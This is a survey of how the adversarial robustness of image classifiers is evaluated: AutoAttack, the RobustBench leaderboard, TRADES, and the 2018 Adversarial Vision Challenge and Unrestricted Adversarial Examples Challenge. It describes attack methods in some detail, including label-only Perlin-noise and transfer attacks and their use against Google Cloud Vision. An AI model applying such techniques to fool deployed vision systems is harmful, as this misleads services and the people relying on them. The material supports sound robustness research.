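AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein blamed many poor evaluations on unsuitable settings, above all the step size of projected gradient descent, or on relying on only one kind of attack.

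Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD, adjusts its step size during the attack. It starts with steps of twice ε, or 16 pixel levels on CIFAR-10, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the first check comes after step 22. If fewer than 17 of those steps raised the loss, the attack halves its step size and continues from the best image found so far. It also halves the step size if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. The early large steps explore the permitted range, and the later small ones refine the best result. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD versions on 32 of 43 models.

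To deal with the scaling problem, Croce and Hein replaced that loss with the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{true}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here *z* stands for the logits. The numerator is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class, and the denominator is the highest logit overall minus the third-highest. If the logits are 9, 4 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/7. Multiplying all three logits by 100 does not change the loss, so inflating a network's logits does not mask its gradient. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has a higher logit than the true class.

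AutoAttack combines four components:

| Component | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Follows the gradient away from the true class | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Follows the gradient towards chosen wrong classes | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB, targeted | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the answer | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
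| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommended this per-image worst case, which differs from both the average and the minimum over attacks that the NIPS organizers computed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the method on a network that classified 46 of 50 unaltered images correctly. The first Auto-PGD attack made it misclassify 19 of the 46, and the second made it misclassify one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images, a score of 52%.

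Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. A version that used more computation left only one exception. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but did not claim that passing it proved a defence robust.

AutoAttack can also be too strong to be informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers on many qualities, used weaker attacks for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

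### A leaderboard for defences

RobustBench began in 2020 as an outgrowth of the AutoAttack leaderboard and uses AutoAttack to test other people's defences. Researchers from Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton built it, along with a library of downloadable robust models. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10 with the same 8-level limit on pixel changes as the MIT challenge.

Croce and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and contain no optimization loop. These rules roughly match the three causes of misleading gradients in the 2018 study. They would exclude the random resizing and padding that came second in the NIPS contest. Croce and colleagues argue that, except where robustness is proven, defences that break the rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules leave out some defences so that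 a fixed set of attacks can estimate the scores of the rest reasonably well.

The leaderboards also rank models on robustness to L2 perturbations and to common corruptions such as fog and blur. Robustness to one type of change may not carry over to another. On 1,000 heavily fogged images, a normally trained network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions.

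The strongest CIFAR-10 networks at various dates show where progress came from:

| Date | Main ingredient | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Larger network and additional images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
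| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The October 2020 network was the most robust of those published by the month the leaderboard was first described. The 2024 network still held the record in April 2026. All the networks in the table use adversarial training, and most of the later gains came from more data and larger networks.

Robust networks also lose some accuracy on unaltered images. A normally trained network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of them correctly, about one point more than the record holder, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.0%. The best ordinary classifiers get close to 100% on CIFAR-10, so the robust network's full loss is larger than that one point. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, finds that the loss has shrunk but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.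 The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list scores 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

### How much of the remaining gap can scale close?

The record holder comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 robustness remained unsolved because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their main formula is

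$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains however large they get.

The fit showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% and beat it by almost a percentage point. A larger training run then produced the 73.71% record.

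In the longer-range predictions, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record run. That is roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates many orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and assumes current training methods, so it is best read as a sign that scale alone will not be enough.

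Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the limit near 90% came from the networks or from the test. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 altered images that their best network had misclassified. If people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy over the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers classified 727 of the images as invalid because too few of each image's four judges, three people and OpenAI's GPT-4, recognized the original class. In 39% of these, most of the human judges saw the same wrong class as the network. The limit of 8 levels was supposed to guarantee that the true class stayed the same, but it sometimes fails to do so when the attack targets a robust network.

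Their human estimate has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. It comes from only three researchers, and nobody designed an attack to fool them in particular. The reported figures also imply that the researchers misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Both rise by about six points, so the network remains about 17 points behind people. Invalid images therefore don't explain why networks do so much worse than people, though they may explain why nobody can reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend attacks that produce only valid images. The 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest had already used human judges to decide whether an image was valid.

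### Defences that fit the test

Because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, researchers can adjust a defence until AutoAttack fails on it without making it resist other attacks, perhaps without intending to. RobustBench therefore records each network's robust accuracy under both AutoAttack and the strongest attack anyone has reported, and ranks networks by the second figure.

The clearest cases are networks built by adding a component to an existing robust network. One such component, MeanSparse, removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average and blocks the gradient where it does so. Another entry adds a neural ODE block, which performs part of the network's computation by solving a differential equation. The table compares each modified network with the one it was built on.

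| Addition | Dataset | Original network, best attack | Modified network, AutoAttack | Modified network, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four modified networks scored higher than the originals under AutoAttack but lower under stronger attacks. For MeanSparse, the attackers used Auto-PGD with BPDA to get around the blocked gradient. For the neural ODE, adding examples transferred from the original network was enough. If the leaderboard ranked by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would hold the CIFAR-10 record, even though its change appears to have made the network slightly worse.

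Ordinary adversarially trained networks have fared much better. When someone found a stronger attack on one, its accuracy usually fell by less than 0.15 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to be a good measure for the kind of defence it was developed on, but less reliable for defences with unusual components, which researchers with new ideas are likely to submit.

Croce and colleagues reply that adaptive attacks are useful but slow to develop and impossible to standardize, because each is made for a particular defence. They therefore restrict which defences can enter, run AutoAttack on all of them and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. This worked for MeanSparse. But for most entries, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack are identical, and the leaderboard does not show whether anyone tried an adaptive attack.

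Another option is to let software assemble the attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents an automatic search for a good combination of AutoAttack's components. An expert no longer has to pick the set by hand, and the search could be repeated as defences change. The result would still contain only variations on known attacks, though, and a defence with an unfamiliar component may need an attack that nobody has written yet.

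## The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

Two years before AutoAttack, the organizers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge dealt with misleading gradients by giving attackers no access to gradients. Attackers could send images to the model they were attacking, but it returned only a label. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, ran the challenge for the NIPS 2018 conference. It had separate tracks for defences, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks, and was open from 18 July to 1 November.

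### Why the organizers changed the design

Among the organizers, Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain had led the 2017 competition, and the Tübingen group had run the Robust Vision Benchmark since August 2017. In their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) criticized both contests. Attackers in the 2017 competition could not query the models they targeted, so their attacks were generic and much easier to resist than attacks built for a particular model.

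At the other extreme, the Robust Vision Benchmark ran submitted models against many attacks with access to each model's gradients and confidence scores. The organizers considered this useful for measuring robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario, because a system such as an autonomous car does not reveal either. Gradients and scores are also easy to mask, and masking does not stop an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

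The proposal also claims that the 2017 contest showed ensemble adversarial training to be an effective defence against transfer attacks. The average scores support this claim, but the worst-case scores do not. Transfer also mattered a great deal in 2018.

### Rules and scoring

Models classified 64-by-64-pixel images into 200 classes. The organizers chose Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, because the full dataset would have required too much computing from entrants and CIFAR-10 images are often hard even for people to recognize. They collected the test images themselves and kept them secret.

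An attack could query a model up to 1,000 times per image. Models had to be deterministic, always giving the same label for the same input, which ruled out random resizing. They also had to be stateless, because a model with memory could have stored the original photograph and repeated its label for every later near-copy.

There was no epsilon. Attackers looked for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that produced a wrong label, and defenders tried to make that change as large as possible. For a model *m*, the score was

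$$\mathrm{ModelScore}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S} \; \min_{a \in A_5} \left\| \hat{s}_a(s,m) - s \right\|_2$$

Here *S* is the set of test images, *A*₅ the five best attacks, and ŝₐ(*s*, *m*) the altered version of image *s* that attack *a* found against the model. Higher is better. An attack's score, where lower is better, pooled its distances over all images and the five best models, *M*₅:

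$$\mathrm{AttackScore}(a) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S,\; m \in M_5} \left\| \hat{s}_a(s,m) - s \right\|_2$$

If an attack failed on an image, the organizers recorded the distance from that image to a plain grey one. Suppose, to keep the numbers few, that one model faces two attacks on three images:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
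| 2 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30.0 (failed) | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The model scores 2.0, the median of the last column. Against this model alone, attack A scores 6.0 and attack B scores 3.1, so B ranks higher. Failing on image 3 affects A's score no more than a distance of 7 would have.

Taking the smallest distance for each image gives a per-image worst case, which is a stricter test than the averages used in 2017. Taking the median across images then makes the test less strict. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, the page that explained the defence track to entrants, a model scored zero on any image it misclassified before alteration. If the model in the example misclassified image 2, its three distances would be 2.0, 0 and 5.5, and its score would still be 2.0. A defender could therefore score zero on nearly half of the images without lowering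 its overall score, as long as the rest were hard to attack.

Scoring against only five opponents reduced the computation needed. A full comparison of 100 models and 100 attacks on 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image, would have taken two billion queries, or up to 925 days on one graphics processor. The organizers instead ran a knockout. They compared all entries on ten images, dropped the worse half, and repeated with more images until ten models and ten attacks remained. This took at most 82 days of processor time. They held two knockouts during the contest to update the top five, and a final one whose last stage used 500 new images.

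### Results

In their report on the contest, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) counted 352 participants in the defence track, 96 in the untargeted track and 63 in the targeted track, and well over 3,000 submissions in all. Other counts are lower. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) mention more than 60 teams in *Guessing Smart*. The winners of the defence track mention about 2,000 submissions, probably for their own track only, since its AIcrowd page shows a count of 1,981.

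| Track | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Petuum-CMU | Wilson | JeromeR |
| Untargeted attack | JeromeR | csy530216 | Petuum-CMU |
| Targeted attack | Petuum-CMU | ttbrunner | JeromeR |

Petuum-CMU (from the company Petuum, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Virginia) and JeromeR (from ÉTS Montreal) placed in all three tracks, probably because a good defence gave them much of what they needed for a good attack. Both teams attacked by transfer from models they had trained to be robust, and JeromeR found that adversarially trained source models gave better attack directions than ordinary ones.

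All three leading defences used some form of adversarial training. Brunner and colleagues remark that denoisers, like the one that won in 2017, were "notably absent" among the winners. They don't explain why, but Athalye and Carlini's findings earlier that year about the 2017 denoiser may have discouraged entrants from using denoisers.

After the contest, the organizers retested the three winning defences with four gradient-based attacks that had full access to the models. The defences had clearly beaten the baselines against label-only attacks limited to 1,000 queries, but only a small part of that improvement carried over to the white-box test.

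### TRADES

The winning defence used a training method called TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) describe in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The paper splits the robust error, the share of images on which an attacker within the limit can get a wrong answer, into the natural error and the boundary error. The natural error is the share that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary.

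Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker who can shift the input by ε can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but the attacker cannot change its answer, so its robust error stays at 50%.

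TRADES turns the two parts into two terms of a training loss:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E} \left[ \mathcal{L}(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|X' - X\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(X), f(X')) \right]$$

*X* is an image, *Y* its true label, *f* the network and 𝓛 the cross-entropy loss. The first term penalizes wrong predictions on the unaltered image. The second penalizes the largest change in the network's prediction that a permitted alteration *X′* can cause. This second term compares the network's predictions on the original and altered images, so it also works on images without labels, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction on the altered image with the true label.

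Zhang and colleagues search for *X′* with projected gradient descent, starting from a copy of the image with a little random noise. Without the noise, the model would give the same answer for both images, so the gradient would be zero. They prove that a loss of this form bounds the robust error for two classes. The version for many classes is a heuristic extension.

The factor 1/λ sets the price of robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a modest network on CIFAR-10 at different settings and attacked it with twenty steps of projected gradient descent, under a limit of about 8 levels:

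| 1/λ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about four. Raising it again to 5 increased robust accuracy by only six more points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by another five. With a larger network and 1/λ set to 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under this attack, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but it was about two points less accurate on unaltered images.

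For the contest, the team trained three networks of different sizes this way and took a weighted sum of their logits, with half of the weight on the largest network. The entry's mean L2 distance was 11.41% above the runner-up's, but this is not the official margin because the contest ranked entries by the median. The scoring suited the method because a defender could accept errors on some unaltered images in exchange for larger distances on the others.

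### Attacks with a thousand queries

The starting point for label-only attacks was the Boundary Attack, which members of the Tübingen group had published shortly before. In a targeted attack, it begins with an image of the target class and moves it towards the original photograph until the label is about to change. It then repeatedly takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant, takes a small step towards the original, and queries the model. If the label is still the target class, it keeps the new image, and otherwise it tries another direction. The attack typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries to get close to the original.

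With only 1,000 queries, most of the leading teams used transfer to choose a direction and spent their queries finding how far to go. JeromeR computed attack directions on eleven models of its own. For each direction, it increased the size of the change until the target model's label flipped, then used binary search to find the point where the flip occurred. It kept the smallest change that worked and refined it with the Boundary Attack. In targeted attacks, this search often found nothing, and the program then returned a training image of the target class.

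Brunner and his colleague Frederik Diehl, entering as ttbrunner, came second in the targeted track by modifying the Boundary Attack's random steps. The original attack draws a random change for each pixel independently, which produces fine-grained noise. Brunner and Diehl had noticed that most of the successful defences of 2017 tended to remove such noise, so they drew their steps from Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique that produces smooth, cloud-like patterns in which neighbouring pixels change together.

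They also tilted each step towards a gradient computed on other models:

$$\eta_{biased} = (1 - w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}$$

Here η is the random step, η_PG is the sideways part of the gradient and *w* is the strength of the bias, which they set to 0.5. If the gradient is misleading, a pure transfer attack would fail, while this attack slows down but can still succeed because the random part keeps searching in other directions. The gradients came from two baseline models that the organizers had given all participants, whereas most of the other leading attackers had trained larger sets of their own models.

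Against the five best defences, the plain Boundary Attack reached a median distance of 20.2. Perlin noise reduced this to 15.1, and adding the gradients reduced it to 9.5. Perlin noise was also effective by itself. As a test, Brunner and colleagues submitted an untargeted attack that only drew random Perlin patterns and shrank them whenever one worked. Its median distance was 4.28, compared with 11.15 for ordinary noise, which was good enough for the top ten.

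The second-place untargeted attack, by Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University, also relied on smooth noise. It drew noise on a 10-by-10 grid and enlarged it to cover the central 40 by 40 pixels of the image, where the object usually is. This reduced the search from 12,288 numbers to 300. The attack also used its successful steps to choose which directions to try again.

AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists a best score of 1.600. Spread evenly over an image with colour values from 0 to 1, that distance would change each value by just under four levels out of 255. The changes made in targeted attacks were much larger, and some contained recognizable features of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

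### How realistic was label-only access?

Attackers of a deployed service often face an interface like the contest's. Brunner and colleagues tried their method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose list of classes they did not know. They used only its labels, although it also returned confidence scores. After 346 queries, the service labelled a photograph of a person as a bear. After 1,000 queries on a street scene, its labels no longer included pedestrians. The changes to the images were visible, but the researchers judged them small enough to fool someone who was not suspicious.

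Other parts of the contest were further from practice. Every entrant could train on the same Tiny ImageNet data as the defenders, which made transfer easier than it would be against a company's private model. The stateless rule kept defenders from tracking queries, whereas the operator of a real service could notice a thousand near-copies of one photograph and block the sender. The attackers' goal was still the smallest possible L2 change. The proposal gives the example of a cheque for $10 that a machine reads as $1,000,000, but a forger only needs the image to get past anyone who checks it and gains nothing by making the change 10% smaller. Minimal distance makes more sense for the organizers' other purpose, which was to measure how far a model's boundaries lie from ordinary images.

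The limit of 1,000 queries was a compromise between these purposes. An attacker who wants to avoid attention might plausibly stay within it, but it is too low to establish that a model is robust. It was also restrictive for larger images. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the biased attack met its distance target for 10% of images after 1,000 queries and for 85% after 15,000, compared with 33% for the plain Boundary Attack after 15,000.

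After the challenge, decision-based attacks became a supplementary check for people testing their own defences. In a 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues advise authors to try at least one, since it can expose masked gradients. But a researcher who has a model's weights has little reason to work from labels alone. AutoAttack includes no decision-based attack, and its only gradient-free component, Square Attack, uses the model's scores. RobustBench's entry rules also exclude most of the defences for which a label-only attack would be most informative.

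## The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

On 13 September 2018, while the Adversarial Vision Challenge was running, Google Brain announced a contest with no limit on what an attacker could change. Five Google researchers and Paul Christiano of OpenAI asked for a classifier that could tell birds from bicycles and would never be confidently wrong about any picture of either. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, wrote that attackers could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, edit images together or use a generative model. The organizers planned a warm-up with fixed attacks, then the contest itself, with prizes for attackers and defenders. No public record shows that the contest itself began.

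### Why drop the limit?

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set out the detailed proposal in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They argued that there are many ways to fool a classifier and that a defence against one need not work against another. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture or tries photographs until one fools it. They were also concerned about accidents. For example, a home assistant that is unsure which contact its owner named can ask, but one that is confidently wrong sends a private message to the wrong person.

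Song, Shu and colleagues had proposed the idea a few months earlier, in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (May 2018). In their threat model, the attacker generates images from scratch, without norm limits.

Brown and colleagues also estimated the share of all possible images that the usual limit covers. If each pixel may move by up to 16 levels, it can take about 32 of its 256 values, or one in eight. A 229-by-229 image has 52,441 pixels, so the limit permits about one in 8⁵²⁴⁴¹ of all possible images for each test image. They put the total for an ImageNet test set at one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, though their formula gives about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Neither number matters much, because nearly all possible images are random static.

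Without the norm limit, organizers could no longer assume that an altered photograph kept its original label, so people would have to label each image.

### Bird, bicycle or abstain

The organizers took photographs from Open Images, a public collection, and asked several paid workers to label each one. They kept a photograph only if every worker agreed that it obviously showed a bird or obviously showed a bicycle. They wanted a task that people do reliably and that existing models could do perfectly on ordinary test images, but that nobody could solve with hand-written rules. If such rules could solve it, they expected the best entries to barely meet the contest's definition of machine learning.

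Attackers' images would go through a similar check by at least three workers. Each worker says whether the image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, and answers "definitely" only if confident that no other worker would disagree. The image counts only if all of them answer definitely yes for one class and definitely no for the other, so a picture of a bird riding a bicycle is excluded. The object must also fill at least half of the image, with no part cut off or hidden. Drawings and toys are not allowed, but photorealistic renderings are.

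The model could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and abstaining on an attacker's image never counted as an error. This made the goal conceivable, because the model only had to detect when its answer might be wrong, rather than correctly classify every picture of a bird or a bicycle that anyone could make. Defenders could use any mechanism to decide when to abstain, such as rejecting every image that lay close to the model's decision boundary or showed signs of tampering.

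A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so the rules also required models to answer at least 80% of a set of ordinary images without a mistake. The organizers kept this set private because a defender who knew the images could have built a model that answered those and abstained on everything else. The organizers also reserved the right to run further tests if they suspected overfitting.

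The contest did not penalize models for abstaining under attack, although abstaining can be harmful in practice. For example, an attacker could endanger cyclists by making a car's vision system abstain whenever one appears.

### Ninety days without an error

Attackers would receive the model's weights and the code for training and running it. In the two NIPS contests, attackers had received none of these for their target models. Brown and colleagues wanted a model that made no confident mistakes, rather than one whose mistakes were hard to find, and secrecy would have made it hard to tell the two apart.

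Every few weeks a review board would "stake" the most promising defences by attaching a small cash prize to each for whoever broke it first. A team could also stake its own defence by putting up the prize money, which it would get back if nobody broke the defence. Attackers could send images at any time, and one valid image was enough to break a defence. At the end of each week the organizers would publish that week's images and pass them to the workers. Defenders could appeal against a verdict.

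Half of the prize pool would go to the first staked defence to survive for 90 days, and the other half to attackers. The proposal did not fix the size of the pool. The long period let attackers move last and gave them time to build attacks against a specific model. Before paying, the review board would re-examine every image that the workers had rejected, because a single wrongly rejected image would mean that the defence had failed.

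New defences had to resist every attack image submitted so far, so a team could not keep entering models with a known weakness. Each defence also had to process at least one image a minute on a standard graphics processor and come with readable code. Without those two rules, a defence might have survived because it was too slow for attackers to run or too hard for them to understand.

### The warm-up

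Before opening the contest, the organizers wanted to know whether anyone could beat three fixed attacks. Two of them altered pixels under a norm limit without using the model's gradients. SPSA estimates the gradient by sending the model slightly different versions of an image and comparing the probabilities it returns, while the Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted labels. The third attack rotated and shifted the image, trying a grid of combinations until the model made a mistake.

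The organizers warned that "uninteresting defenses" would pass this test, and they wrote one to show this. Its few lines of code added random noise to the image and rounded the model's output to exactly 0 or 1. The noise moved the decision boundary slightly at every query, so the Boundary Attack could not follow it. The rounding removed the small differences in probability that SPSA measures. Together, these steps stopped both pixel attacks completely, though the model was no better at recognizing birds. The defense did not work against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries every option.

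The project's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, has a leaderboard for the warm-up:

| Entry | Date | Unaltered images | Common corruptions | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
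| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended network trained on bird-or-bicycle images | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

All the scores are for 80% coverage, meaning that the model answers 80% of the images. The undefended ImageNet network correctly classified 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images, so most of the difficulty lay in the two pixel attacks. The warm-up therefore mainly tested norm-bounded robustness, although the contest itself was unrestricted. Some resistance to pixel changes did not guarantee resistance to rotation. On a two-class MNIST version of the warm-up, an adversarially trained baseline scored 19.6% against SPSA and 0% against rotations and shifts.

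The second-placed entry used a variant of TRADES, the training method that had won the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to tolerate spatial changes and trained a model with it on the 30,000 images of the bird-or-bicycle dataset. They attacked the model with the Boundary Attack combined with random spatial changes, and it classified 95% of the images correctly even though people could see the alterations. Some of the bicycles that the attack had pushed towards the model's decision boundary had taken on features of birds. In the full contest, human judges might have thrown out some of these images as ambiguous, but one valid image among the 5% that the model got wrong would have broken it.

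Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, whose code is in DeepMind's repository, took first place with a perfect score. The organizers had taken the SPSA attack from a paper whose first author was Uesato. He and Qin presumably did not rely on the noise-and-rounding trick, but the organizers had warned that a perfect score alone could not rule it out.

### No record of a launch

The last status notice on the repository's front page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, is dated April 2020. According to the notice, the organizers were checking Qin's claim to have solved the warm-up and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, still gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the repository's last change. It places the repository under the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making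 organization. Neither page mentions a launch, a prize or a reason the contest did not go ahead.

### Judges, single errors and an easy task

Human judging limits how many attacks a contest can handle. The proposal allowed each team ten images a day, or 30 judgements with three workers per image. In 2017, software had scored the winning defence alone on about 725,000 images. Paying the workers was probably affordable. *SCOOTER*, the 2025 framework for human judging, suggests sessions of 18 minutes at £9 an hour. At that rate, the more than 34,000 ratings from its own 346 participants would have cost about £930 before fees. The bird-or-bicycle workers had more to do per image, though, including outlining the object. The organizers' own work may have been the heavier burden, since they would have had to run weekly rounds and hear appeals for at least three months.

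Because one error breaks a defence, a model that errs on one image in ten million fails just as an undefended one does, if somebody finds the image. Brown and colleagues knew that readers might think the goal impossible, given how little progress the field had made even on small perturbations. They answered that letting models abstain and choosing an unambiguous task made it tractable. They also considered smaller prizes for defences that lasted less than 90 days, which would have provided a way to rank the failures. But how long a defence survives depends on how hard people try to break it, which depends partly on the size of the prize, so surviving 90 days with a small prize would have been weak evidence that no image could break the defence.

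The third difficulty is that telling birds from bicycles has no practical use. The organizers made the task easy on purpose. If researchers cannot secure a model on two classes that people never confuse, they are unlikely to do it for street scenes. Success would have been much weaker evidence about real tasks, which contain ambiguous cases, and Brown and colleagues concede that a guarantee against confident mistakes may be possible only for unambiguous tasks. The simple task did give the contest a clear test of whether an attack had worked. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on language models no longer has such a clear test. Carlini co-wrote both papers.

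### Later tests of unforeseen and unrestricted attacks

One way to avoid human judges is to use a fixed set of attacks of kinds that the defence was not trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) did this with ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that includes four new attacks. Tom Brown, by then at OpenAI, was a co-author. The paper found that existing defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that the usual L-infinity tests gave a narrow picture of robustness. Once the attacks are published, however, defenders can train on them, so the benchmark works only if everyone agrees not to.

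Other researchers built stronger unrestricted attacks. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic images from two sets of internal variables. Style variables control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and noise variables control fine detail. The attack adjusts these variables rather than the pixels, following the classifier's gradient until the classifier errs. The resulting image is far from the original in pixel distance but still looks like a photograph. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 such images, and the majority label matched the true class 99.2% of the time. Majority agreement is a looser standard than the unanimity that the bird-or-bicycle contest required.

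Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a defence mathematically proven to be robust to small L2 changes. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 37.8% when they altered the noise variables and to 21.7% when they altered the style. The proof still holds, since these images lie outside the distance it covers. Training a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes on the new images raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 78.4%, and its accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 89.5%. That result shows resistance only to one generator's images, though, and Poursaeed and colleagues say that unrestricted attacks are hard to compare fairly and that it is unclear what a provable defence against them would mean.

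A 2021 contest extended unrestricted attacks to ImageNet, but most papers in this area had no judges like those in a contest. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, surveyed the methods and found too few human evaluations. Their full study, *SCOOTER*, found that some papers had not assessed image quality and others had relied on automatic measures that predict human perception poorly. After screening participants for colour-blindness, it tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Participants could tell the altered images from real ones for all six attacks.

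*SCOOTER* asks its judges something different from what the 2018 contest would have asked. It counts an altered image *x′* as an unrestricted adversarial example only if people would give it the same class as the original, the model gets it wrong, and

$$\left| \mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)] \right| \le \Delta$$

Here *R*_H is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, *x* stands for images from the original source, and Δ is a tolerance, set at 0.2 in the study. Altered images may therefore look at most slightly more tampered with than ordinary ones. *SCOOTER* lists this limit among the properties that the 2018 proposal and the later contest informally assumed, but the 2018 rules concerned only what the image showed. An obviously recoloured picture of a bicycle could have won a prize, as could an untouched photograph of a bird that happened to fool the model. *SCOOTER*'s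 definition excludes the bird photograph because nobody altered it.

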